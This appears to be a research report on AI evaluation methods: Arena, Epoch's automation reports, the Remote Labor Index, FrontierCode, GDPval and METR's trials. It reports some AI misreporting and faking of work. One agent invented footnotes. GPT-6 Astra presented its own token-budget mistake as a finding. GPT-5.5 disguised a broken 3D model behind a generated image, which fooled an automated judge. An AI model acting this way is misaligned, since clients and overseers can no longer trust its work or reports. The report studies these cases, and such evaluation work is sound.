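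Length mattered far more than the other features. After the correction, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 model rose. In 2025 the operators made the corrected ranking the default.

The correction can go too far, because the formula doesn't distinguish padding from extra length that covers a case the shorter answer missed. It also adjusts only for features that somebody thought to measure, and flattery is harder to count than headings or bold type.

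#### Finding the traits that win votes

*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to look for such features without choosing them in advance. An AI model reads pairs of answers and proposes traits on which they differ, such as how formal or funny they are. A panel of AI judges then compares each pair on each trait, and the program drops any trait on which the judges can't agree. It uses the remaining traits to predict which model wrote each answer and which answer the human voter preferred. Finally, it goes back to the pairs it predicted badly and looks for traits it missed.

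Dunlap and colleagues tried this on arena contests between Llama 3 70B, an earlier Meta model, and two rivals, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Llama 3 had ranked surprisingly high given its scores on other tests. According to the method, its answers were friendlier, funnier and somewhat more controversial than its rivals'. The method used such traits to identify which model had written an answer with 80% accuracy, and to predict the voter's choice with 61% accuracy.

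Guessing would predict the voter's choice 50% of the time, so the traits explain some of the votes but leave most of the disagreement unexplained. The result is also a correlation, so voters may have liked the humour or something else that tends to come with it. A company choosing a model to summarise contracts can still use the method to see that some of a model's votes probably came from jokes, and discount them.

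#### The site in 2026

The research project has become a business, which investors valued at $1.7 billion in January 2026, the same month it shortened its name to Arena. It sells evaluation services, and its customers include developers whose models it ranks. This gives outsiders another reason to want the votes and the rules for private testing published, though it doesn't mean that the rankings favour those customers.

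The voting method, which Artificial Analysis also uses in AA-3D, suits work that a person can judge at a glance, but it is much less suitable for a 20-page research report, because few volunteers will read two such reports and check the figures.

### One researcher's own job

Work of that kind needs judges who know what a good result looks like and are willing to spend time assessing it. Anson Ho, who led the work on the combined benchmark scale at Epoch AI, began by acting as the judge himself. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), he explains that most benchmarks are confined to tidy tasks because developers need to run them quickly and grade them automatically. He proposes giving up some rigour for realism.

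Ho chose three tasks that he or his colleagues had done, and spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get AI agents to do each one. He counted an agent as successful if he would have used its output in practice, and none succeeded.

| Task | What went wrong | When Ho gave AI an even chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild a website for exploring an economic model | The site worked, but many of its predictions were wrong and some features were missing | Late 2027 |
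| Write a newsletter article from supplied data | Stiff style, errors and unexplained terms, even after feedback | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites | The best agent copied the main text to one site, then invented the footnotes | Mid-2028 |

The second task shows what this kind of judge can contribute. Claude Opus 4.5's first draft left out graphs and even some of the survey questions the article was about. Ho gave the model two rounds of feedback, about 40 comments in total, as his colleagues do for him. It added the graphs and links, and a grader checking for those would have recorded a big improvement. But new faults appeared, and Ho decided that rewriting the article from scratch would be easier than repairing it.

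The third task takes Ho about two hours and is mostly tedious copying. Claude, working through a browser, couldn't select all the text, so it read the document one screenshot at a time. ChatGPT Atlas did better until it reached the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

This is still close to a vibe test. One person chose tasks he expected to be difficult for AI, made a limited effort with each model and decided whether he liked the result. But he set his standard in advance and published his forecasts, so readers can later check whether he was right.

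### Marking AI like an employee

Epoch AI then turned the idea into a regular test, the Epoch Automation Reports. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October version, in which six models attempted 11 tasks from five areas of Epoch's work: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task, with no human help.

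The main change from Ho's trial was the rubric. People at Epoch marked each piece of work against the criteria they would apply to a human employee's. A score of 100% means Epoch would be happy to hand the task over to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came first with an average of 65%.

#### Why 65% is still a failure

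Hong and colleagues point out that a manager at Epoch would have rejected every one of these pieces of work or sent it back for revision, even though 65% is usually a passing mark in an exam.

The criteria aren't equally difficult or important. Models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into useful experiments. In one small trial, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, and 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Its report could have met many criteria for structure and clarity and still led a reader to a false conclusion.

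Another reason is that the average share of criteria a model meets can rise a long way before a manager can stop checking its work. Suppose a task has 20 criteria and the work is usable only if it meets them all. If a model met each criterion independently 65% of the time, its work would be usable about once in 5,500 attempts. At 95% per criterion it would succeed 36% of the time, and at 99%, 82% of the time. Real criteria aren't independent, since a model that understands the task will tend to meet many of them together, but the last few points can still make a big difference.

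That has already happened with one task, a basic chart-making exercise. Epoch dropped it from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The model still couldn't do more demanding design work. Given many examples of Epoch's style, it produced a graphic so crammed with information that it failed to communicate, while one of Epoch's designers made a clean, simple chart.

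Dropping tasks that models can do keeps the test difficult, but it also holds down the average. If 11 tasks average 65%, adding a twelfth with a score of 100% raises the average to about 68%. Someone who compares only the averages from one edition to the next could therefore miss some of the progress.

#### The November results

In November Epoch tested six recent models, including two new ones from Anthropic and OpenAI. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%.

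The two models are roughly level at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmarks into a single scale. A few days earlier, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) had reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 scored a record 174, five points above the previous best. A company relying on the index alone would have had little reason to prefer either model for this kind of work.

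A 17-point gap is large, but it comes from a small number of tasks. If the difference between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of the average gap on a set of 11 tasks, as in October, would be about 7.5 points. A 17-point lead would then probably be real, though a 5-point lead could easily be luck. The lead would also be measured only on Epoch's work, so a law firm or a game studio might find the opposite.

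Marking by hand also gave Epoch details that a ranking would leave out. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would, but not as well as an employee. On research tasks, Hong found that models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important results. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a good reason not to have them do the marking.

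### Work that clients paid for

Epoch's test covers a single small organisation, while the Remote Labor Index applies a similar standard to freelance work in many trades. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, released the index in October 2025. It contains 240 projects that freelancers had completed, including architectural plans, animations, games and data analysis. According to Austin County News Online's *AI fails 97.5% of the time*, the human work took over 6,000 hours and was worth $140,000, an average of about 25 hours and $580 per project.

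The AI agent gets the client's brief and accompanying files. In one project, the client wants a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company and supplies only a recorded voiceover. In another, the client wants a new 3D model of an engagement ring, with a marquise-cut stone in place of the original emerald-cut one. Human raters inspect the output in a web viewer and judge it against the freelancer's own work, according to Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us*.

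The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the raters consider the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. It gives no partial credit, so an agent that produced a nearly acceptable version of every project would score zero, whereas it might score 90% on Epoch's rubric. The automation rate is easier to interpret, but it doesn't measure how close the failed projects came to being acceptable.

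At launch, the best of six AI systems completed six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 completed 38, or 15.8%, less than eight months later. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20 and GPT-5.5 completed 15. The standard error of Fable 5's rate is about 2.4 percentage points, so the rise is much too large to be chance.

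Stronger harnesses also contributed to the rise from 2.5% to 15.8%. The organisers gave the newer models more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours for each project. They also added a second agent that reviews the work as a demanding client would and sends it back for changes. They say this reviewer improves the results. It's hard to know how much of the rise came from the models themselves without running an older model in the new harness, though the distinction may not matter to a client who only wants the work done.

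The results also cast doubt on using time horizons for this kind of work. That method assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI. On the Remote Labor Index, success didn't fall as human working time rose, and if anything rose slightly. Models can fail to transcribe music that a skilled professional transcribes quickly, yet produce in minutes some digital art that takes a person hours. Since few models had scored much above zero, the pattern may change as they improve.

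#### Replacing the human judges

Paying people to inspect 240 projects for every new model is expensive, so the organisers built an automated judge. It was an AI agent that opened both sets of files, inspected them and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. They adjusted its strictness until it matched the human verdicts on four earlier models, which had a combined automation rate of 3.3%. Then they tried it on two models that it hadn't judged before:

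| Model | Human judges | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but it overstated the new models' success by a factor of two to three. An error of that size would badly mislead anyone using the index to estimate how much freelance work AI can do.

One of GPT-5.5's projects helps explain the error. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied a good-looking picture, but had made it with an image generator. The 3D model that should have produced the picture was a malformed, untextured shape. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and look around. The Center for AI Safety argues that AI judges are bad at this, and AI workers are bad at the projects, because both have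 trouble operating professional software.

Automated grading works better on simpler material. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) found it about as accurate as human grading and cheaper, and recommends it to replace or support non-expert graders. An evaluator could reasonably use an AI judge to sort hundreds of short written answers and keep the specialists for work like the bathroom. But the Remote Labor Index's judge also looked accurate until newer models arrived, so evaluators need to keep checking automated verdicts against human ones.

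### Cost, speed and repeatability

Arena votes are cheap because visitors provide them in return for free use of the models, but the operators have less control over the testing. They can't make visitors ask about tax law or check an answer before voting, and they can't rate a new model until enough people have compared it with others. Outsiders can recalculate the ratings if the operators release the votes, but nobody can repeat the exercise exactly, since next month's visitors will bring different questions.

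Epoch's method needs far fewer judgements, but each takes much longer. Six models and 11 tasks produce 66 pieces of work, and someone has to read the reports, try the data tools and look for mistakes such as the faulty token budget. If each took an hour, one specialist would spend more than a week and a half of working time on every edition, not counting the time spent writing the rubrics. Epoch can reuse its tasks and rubrics, which makes its results easier to compare over time than Arena's. But each model attempts each task only once, so it might do noticeably better or worse on another day.

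The Remote Labor Index costs even more. Its organisers allowed up to $50 of model use per project, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens are more expensive. If every project reached that limit, running Fable 5 on all 240 would cost $36,000, or nearly $950 for each of the 38 that the judges accepted. Most projects stay below the limit, so the actual cost of model use is lower, but that excludes the cost of having judges inspect all 240. In return, the projects and the professionals' work stay fixed, and new judges can look at the same files and say whether they agree.

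## Do benchmark scores predict how useful a model is?

Itzhak and colleagues found that 86% of the users they surveyed had tried a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. Whether this counts against benchmarks depends on what people expect a score to show. Some people claim only that different benchmarks agree on which models are better. Others claim that a benchmark measures the ability it names, such as reasoning, or that a model with a higher score is more useful at work.

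Any of these can be true without the others. For example, a school's history and geography exams may rank pupils in nearly the same order because both reward good writing, but that ranking may not predict who will make a good tour guide.

### What the tests measure

To build a benchmark, researchers turn an abstract ability into tasks and a scoring rule. GSM8K, for example, turns "multi-step mathematical reasoning" into school word problems with one right answer each. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines how well researchers do this. Its 29 reviewers read 445 papers that introduced benchmarks at leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024.

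About 78% of the papers defined the ability they were testing, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as definitions of "harmlessness" often are. About 41% of the benchmarks used at least some invented tasks, such as questions about what the characters in a fictional conversation believe. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a correct database query. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, so readers of the other papers can't easily tell whether a difference in scores is due to chance.

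Just over half the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured the intended ability, and 31% compared it with a more realistic setting. Small details of a task can affect what a score predicts. AIME, the most popular benchmark in the launch announcements of 2025, comes from an exam that bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues point out that a high score on such problems wouldn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

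A benchmark with these design and reporting faults can still measure what it is meant to. An optician's chart measures eyesight well, even though reading letters off it is an artificial task. The percentages are also approximate, since agreement between two reviewers of the same paper averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

#### Comparing 56 benchmarks

Researchers can also check what benchmarks measure by running many of them on the same models and comparing the results. Desai, Truong and colleagues did this with 53 models and 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), using two ideas from the social sciences.

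Convergent validity means that scores on tests of the same ability correlate strongly. If two reasoning benchmarks rank the same models in very different orders, one of them may not measure reasoning, or the two may rely on different definitions of it. Discriminant validity means that scores on tests of different abilities correlate less. If a reasoning benchmark correlates as strongly with knowledge benchmarks as with other reasoning benchmarks, its scores provide little evidence that it measures reasoning in particular.

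The researchers sorted the benchmarks into four kinds of capability and seven kinds of safety. They left out eight benchmarks that were saturated or gave unreliable rankings, then calculated a rank correlation for each pair of the remaining ones. The correlation is 1 if two benchmarks rank the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.

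Benchmarks that test the same capability gave consistent results. But reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as strongly as with one another, and of the four capabilities, only summarisation had benchmark results distinct from the rest.

Answers to individual items gave the same result. A curve like the one Ho and colleagues used can predict such answers from a model's ability and an item's difficulty. If reasoning and knowledge are distinct, giving each model separate abilities for the two should predict unseen answers better than a single ability does. The separate abilities raised accuracy by only 0.011, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Treating two reasoning benchmarks as separate abilities raised it slightly more, by 0.016.

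This doesn't prove that reasoning and knowledge are the same thing. Among children aged 5 to 15, taller ones read better because they are older, but height isn't a measure of reading ability. The models in the study ranged from tiny to very large, and the large ones are probably better at nearly everything. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't remove the effect of this general ability.

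Differences between fields matter more to someone choosing among the best models. On Epoch AI's combined index, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. But Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index and trailed Fable 164 to 167 on the software version, Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. A programmer who looked only at the overall score would have picked Astra, despite its lower software score.

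#### Safety labels and scoring formats

Safety benchmarks agreed much less. Among those that test bias, refusal of harmful requests or detection of unsafe content, correlations between benchmarks with the same label were often close to zero or negative. Desai and colleagues don't treat this as proof of bad design, because "bias" may cover several unrelated problems. Still, a company whose model passes one bias test can't assume it would pass another.

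How closely two benchmarks' results agreed often depended more on their scoring formats than on the concepts they were labeled as measuring. In an analysis that included both factors, sharing a format had about twice as much effect on agreement as sharing a concept. Results from tests that use an AI model to grade free-form answers tended to agree, whatever the subject. Two benchmarks can therefore seem to confirm each other because they share a format.

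BBQ, a popular bias benchmark, probably measures reasoning more than bias. It gives a model a short passage, such as one saying that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy score agreed more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. It is often the only bias result that companies report for a new commercial model, so a model could appear to have become fairer when it has only become better at reading comprehension.

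Other safety tests did measure something distinct. Researchers created over-refusal benchmarks to identify models that refuse harmless requests, a problem ordinary refusal benchmarks can't detect. Models that did well on refusal benchmarks tended to do poorly on over-refusal benchmarks, as one would expect if they were overcautious.

### Passing tests and satisfying maintainers

Whether a higher score means a more useful model depends on the benchmark's predictive validity, or how well it forecasts performance outside the test. Programming is a convenient place to study this because open-source projects already have maintainers who review each proposed change and either merge it into the project or send it back.

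METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares maintainers' decisions with the results of SWE-bench Verified's automated tests. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models and 47 human fixes that the projects had merged. They didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each one. They accepted only 68% of the human fixes.

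Maintainers didn't always accept good human work either, so METR treated a 68% acceptance rate as a score of 100%. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, for example, its adjusted score was 50%. On this scale, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the automated tests. Roughly half the AI changes that passed the tests still fell short after the adjustment. METR's figures imply that maintainers accepted a little under 40% of those changes before the adjustment.

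Some of the rejected changes were just wordy or ignored the project's style. But The Decoder emphasises that many had functional errors, so a change could pass the tests without properly fixing the bug.

METR made the test easier for the models by deleting leftover debugging files, such as the three scripts System A left in the Django example, and by telling maintainers not to ask for new tests. But each model had only one attempt, while a human contributor can usually revise a change after feedback. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems and doesn't claim that the models lack the ability.

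A score of 60% on SWE-bench Verified therefore doesn't mean a model can handle 60% of a project's bug reports, even setting aside the benchmark's faulty items. The score may still help show which model is better, and METR doesn't object to that use. Newer models generally scored higher with the maintainers too, although GPT-5's code quality was well below that of the Anthropic models. It isn't clear whether the gap between test scores and maintainers' scores is growing. Maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but that difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR counted only models that had been the best at their release.

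The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the size of the gap may be different for current models.

### FrontierCode

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has tried to turn the maintainers' standard into a benchmark. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version. More than 20 maintainers wrote its 150 tasks based on their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each.

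Some of a task's criteria are "blockers", requirements a change must meet for a maintainer to accept it. A model that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the rubric it satisfies. The harness runs the project's tests, limits how much code the model may alter, and uses an AI grader for criteria such as readability. It also runs the model's own tests on the original, broken code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there hasn't detected the bug.

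In one task, the model has to write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines without it. Users would see the same text either way, so someone trying the program for ten minutes wouldn't notice the fault. But if someone later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line would go there. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the solution failed.

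Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) announced a harder version in October, with 43% more blockers and more emphasis on thoroughness. For example, the request may describe a bug in one part of the code when a similar part has the same bug. A thorough model fixes both without being told to.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
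| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

The models stayed in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 between the two columns, but the gap between the best and worst grew from 11 points to 28. Someone relying on version 1.1 would have known roughly which models were better, but would have badly underestimated how much better they were at work with unstated requirements.

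#### Did SWE-2 train for the old tests?

SWE-2, Cognition's own model, fell from third place to sixth. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) shows a similar contrast on Terminal-Bench, which tests models on command-line tasks. SWE-2 led the seven listed models on version 2.1 with 92.8%, but it scored 27.3% on version 4, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 55.8% and GPT-6 Astra at 57.9%.

Cognition's training seems to have taught SWE-2 more than the peculiarities of the older tests, even though this result looks like that of a model trained for them. Cognition made SWE-2 by further training an existing model, Kimi K3, so the difference between their scores shows what the extra training added. SWE-2 led K3 by 5.8 points on FrontierCode 1.1 and 6.2 on version 2.0, and by 4.5 points on the old version of Terminal-Bench and 5.8 on the new one. If the training had only taught SWE-2 the older tests' peculiarities,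 its lead should have shrunk on the newer ones.

K3's developers may still have concentrated on the older kind of task. Cognition also wrote both versions of FrontierCode, so a model trained to match Cognition's preferences could have an advantage on each, but that wouldn't explain the Terminal-Bench results.

#### How close FrontierCode comes to real use

Cognition calls version 2.0 its best attempt yet to evaluate user experience. The tasks resemble a programmer's work more than SWE-bench's tidy bug reports do. But in 80% of them, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, partly because audits had found subtle faults in the originals. The benchmark may therefore be stricter than maintainers usually are. Lu and colleagues give no score for human contributors, which makes the 45.5% score hard to interpret. The people METR tested would have scored 68% by METR's standard.

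Companies' private code may be harder still. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents a test on code that the firm licensed from other businesses, with tasks such as correcting bills and calculating taxes. The best model, Fable 5.1, scored 38.8%, but the test has only ten tasks, so the standard error could be as high as 15 points.

None of these benchmarks records what happened when programmers used the models. To show that a FrontierCode score predicts usefulness, Cognition would need evidence that developers spend less time correcting the work of higher-scoring models.

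### Matching experts on GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is an attempt to measure how well models do useful work in 44 occupations, drawn from the nine sectors that contribute most to American gross domestic product (GDP). Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. In one, a concierge at a Hawaiian golf club has to produce an illustrated guide to the booking system.

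Other professionals compare the model's work with an expert's, without knowing which is which. They do this for 220 of the tasks, and each comparison takes over an hour. In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* listed 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. A conference poster by Patwardhan and colleagues gives a lower figure for the top model, about 74%, still well above parity with the experts.

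OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, as EconoTimes (2026) noted in an article about the model's ARC-AGI-3 scores.

An 85% score makes it sound as if a model could do 85% of the job, yet employers still pay people to do most of this work. Part of the reason is that somebody has to check what the model produces. GPT-5 finished its tasks 90 times faster than the experts, but the saving was much smaller once Patwardhan and colleagues allowed for checking and redoing:

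$$T=M+R+(1-w)H.$$

GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task ($M$), and an expert needed about 109 minutes to review the result ($R$). The expert would have taken about 404 minutes to do the task alone ($H$), and the model's work was good enough about 39% of the time ($w$). If the expert redoes the task whenever the model's work isn't good enough, the expected total is $M + R + (1 - w)H$, or about 360 minutes, so using GPT-5 made the expert only 1.12 times as fast as working alone. Letting the model try repeatedly raised this to 1.39. With GPT-4o, whose work was good enough only 12.5% of the time, a single attempt made the expert slower than working alone.

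If $w$ rose to 85% and the other times stayed the same, the task would take about 174 minutes, making the expert 2.3 times as fast. Someone who spends a fifth of their week on tasks like this would save about 11% of their working time. Even a model that never failed would make the expert only 3.6 times as fast, because checking its work takes 109 minutes. The formula ignores that reviewers would probably get quicker with practice, but it also ignores the consequences of serious mistakes. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing answers as catastrophic, meaning that using them in real life could do serious harm.

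### Why use lags behind scores

GDPval's tasks may be too tidy. Each prompt contains everything the model needs, and the model gets one attempt and can't ask a client questions. When the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find data, GPT-5 did worse. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* adds that self-contained tasks miss what happens between them, such as attending meetings and building trust with clients. Hong's finding that none of six leading models met Epoch's employee standard also supports this explanation, which has the most direct evidence because removing context lowered GPT-5's results. Newer models may cope better, though.

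Developers can also train a model to score higher on a particular benchmark. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) reports that the company trained an experimental version of GPT-5 to see if its GDPval results would improve, and they did. Some of that improvement may be real skill, but other gains have little to do with professional ability. A general prompt with instructions to check formatting, among other things, raised GPT-5's win rate by five points. Clients value good formatting too, but the work may be no more accurate.

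Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI emphasise that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, because organisations had to change their rules and habits. They therefore see GDP growth and adoption rates as late signs of what a technology can do. They are right about the history, but supporters of this argument can use it to excuse any disappointing result unless they say how large the effect should be and by when.

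In 2025, METR reported that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI. The best models at the time could solve 40 to 52% of SWE-bench Verified. Slow adoption can't easily explain this result either, because the developers were already using the tools, though some may have needed more practice. The slowdown may not have lasted, since those models were much weaker than today's.

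Large benefits may also be concentrated in a few industries. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from sectors where the best models pay for themselves, not from the whole economy. In a later article, Kan and colleagues argue that Claude Fable 5.2 already costs more than it is worth for many tasks. If they are right, a model could transform chip design while having little effect on national statistics, and a low GDPval score wouldn't have predicted either outcome. But they have an interest in this argument, because their own benchmark is based on the same prediction.

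Much of the extra output may also have little value. One writer on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed in October 2025 that engineers' productivity would less than double even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. That possibility is a good reason not to judge a model's usefulness by how much work it produces.

### Evidence that could settle the matter

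These explanations lead to different predictions. If developers have trained for GDPval, their models should do worse on new tasks that independent professionals write in the same style. If the tasks are too tidy, models should do well on the new tasks but do poorly when a client leaves out half the background. If adoption is the obstacle, companies that have reorganised their work around a model should be gaining much more than companies that have just bought subscriptions.

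In the most convincing test, evaluators would first publish several models' benchmark scores and forecast how much time each model would save. A company would then assign incoming jobs to the models at random, so that staff couldn't give the easy ones to their favourite. It would record how long each job took until the client or manager accepted the result, including time spent on checking and corrections. METR suggests a similar study comparing how long AI agents and people take to produce a finished code change.

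Such a study would need more than two or three models, because chance alone would produce the predicted order one time in six with three models, but only one time in 120 with five.

The company could also collect forecasts from hands-on testers after an afternoon with each model, and from specialists after they mark sample work with a rubric. It could then compare all the forecasts with the time actually saved. A benchmark might rank the models correctly but predict the wrong size of benefit, as SWE-bench Verified seems to. It would then be useful for drawing up a shortlist but a poor guide to how many people to hire.

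## How far can people trust their impressions of a model?

In a randomised trial, METR found that 16 experienced programmers badly misjudged how much time AI was saving them (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*).

### Feeling faster while working slower

The 16 developers had contributed to their open-source projects for five years on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour. Each listed real bugs and features to work on, and forecast how long every task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and a Claude model of the time. They reported how long each task took and usually recorded their screens so the researchers could check that they had followed the rules.

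The developers completed 246 tasks. Beforehand, they expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that the saving was 20%, but tasks had taken 19% longer when they could use AI.

The estimate is rough because it comes from 16 people, and METR (2026) gives a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. But even a 2% slowdown is far from a 20% saving. Outside experts were further off than the developers, with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine-learning specialists 38%.

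The developers could predict fairly well which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts correlated with the actual task times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it. But they misjudged how much difference AI made, which they couldn't observe directly because each task was done only once. Recordings show that with AI they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting the AI, waiting for it and checking its output. Some also found the work less effortful with AI, which could easily make an hour feel shorter.

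The 19% figure describes early 2025 tools used on large projects that the developers knew very well, and is no guide to current models. But users may keep misjudging how a model affects their speed, because even with a better model they can't see how long the job would have taken without it.

### Why the trial was hard to repeat

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. This time the returning developers were an estimated 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The new developers were an estimated 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower.

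METR doesn't trust these numbers and thinks they probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. The pay cut to $50 an hour probably also discouraged some. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

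This kind of selection can hide most of an effect. Suppose AI saves a developer 5% on six tasks and 60% on four others of the same length. The average saving is 27%, but if the developer keeps those four out of the trial, the measured saving will be only 5%. Tasks had also become harder to time, because people worked on something else while an agent was running. One developer completed none of the tasks the coin flip had assigned to be done without AI.

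Based on interviews and surveys, METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than it had a year earlier. Developers who now say AI makes them faster may well be right, but the first group said the same while AI was slowing them down. If people report a speed-up in both cases, no one can tell from their reports whether AI is making them faster.

### What sways a judge

A model's name can affect what people think of it even after they have used it. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 162 people each worked with one of six GPT or Claude models. First they read a page that described the model correctly, or as a stronger or weaker member of the same family. Someone using GPT-3.5 might read that it was GPT-5. Everyone then used the model to recreate a picture, draft a message applying for a sales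 job, and invent funny acronyms.

Before using the model, people who were given a description that overstated it rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those whose description understated it. Using the model narrowed this gap but didn't close it. The quality of the finished work depended on the model people actually used, and the description had no detectable effect on that quality.

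The description did change how people worked. On the acronym task, people who thought they had a stronger model sent shorter messages in quicker succession, and their submissions were about twice as close to the model's wording. Two vibe testers with different expectations may therefore run quite different tests on the same model.

Morabito and colleagues conclude that user ratings measure expectations at least as much as they measure the model, which goes a little further than their data. They found that meeting a person's expectations predicted how much their rating changed, while the quality of the work didn't. But someone who expects an excellent model and gets one has no reason to change their rating. The quality grades were also noisy, which would partly hide any real link. The evidence for the effect of the description is stronger, because the researchers assigned the descriptions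 at random.

#### How much judges agree

Those grades were noisy. GPT-5's rubric-based scores correlated with human raters' scores at only about 0.30, and the human raters agreed with one another no better. Judging whether an acronym is funny is clearly harder than judging the lopsided Chatbot Arena contests, on which experts mostly agreed.

Haldar, in *Human evals are outsourced vibe checks*, suggests that companies test this by having their senior staff review a sample of human evaluators' verdicts together. Haldar expects the staff to disagree with the evaluators and with each other.

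Using more judges helps a lot if their errors are independent. When two raters' scores correlate at $r$, the average of $k$ raters correlates with the average of another $k$ at

$$r_k=\frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}.$$

If the ratings of any two people correlate at $r=0.30$, the average ratings of two panels of ten would correlate at about 0.81. But if all twenty people had read that the model was its maker's flagship, the panels could agree closely and share a bias.

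#### Length, confidence and flattery

Arena's operators had to adjust their ratings because voters favored long answers, but *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) reports an experiment in which extra length had almost no effect on human raters. The raters compared versions of an answer on specific qualities, such as factual consistency, and padding or a change in emotional tone moved their average ratings by less than 0.3 points. They also ignored markers such as an appeal to authority when these were added to otherwise identical answers, whereas AI judges lowered their scores by 0.57 to 1.56 points.

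Both results can be right. Arena voters choose an overall winner, and the longer answer may be the better one. The raters in the experiment answered a narrower question, which may have kept their attention on the substance.

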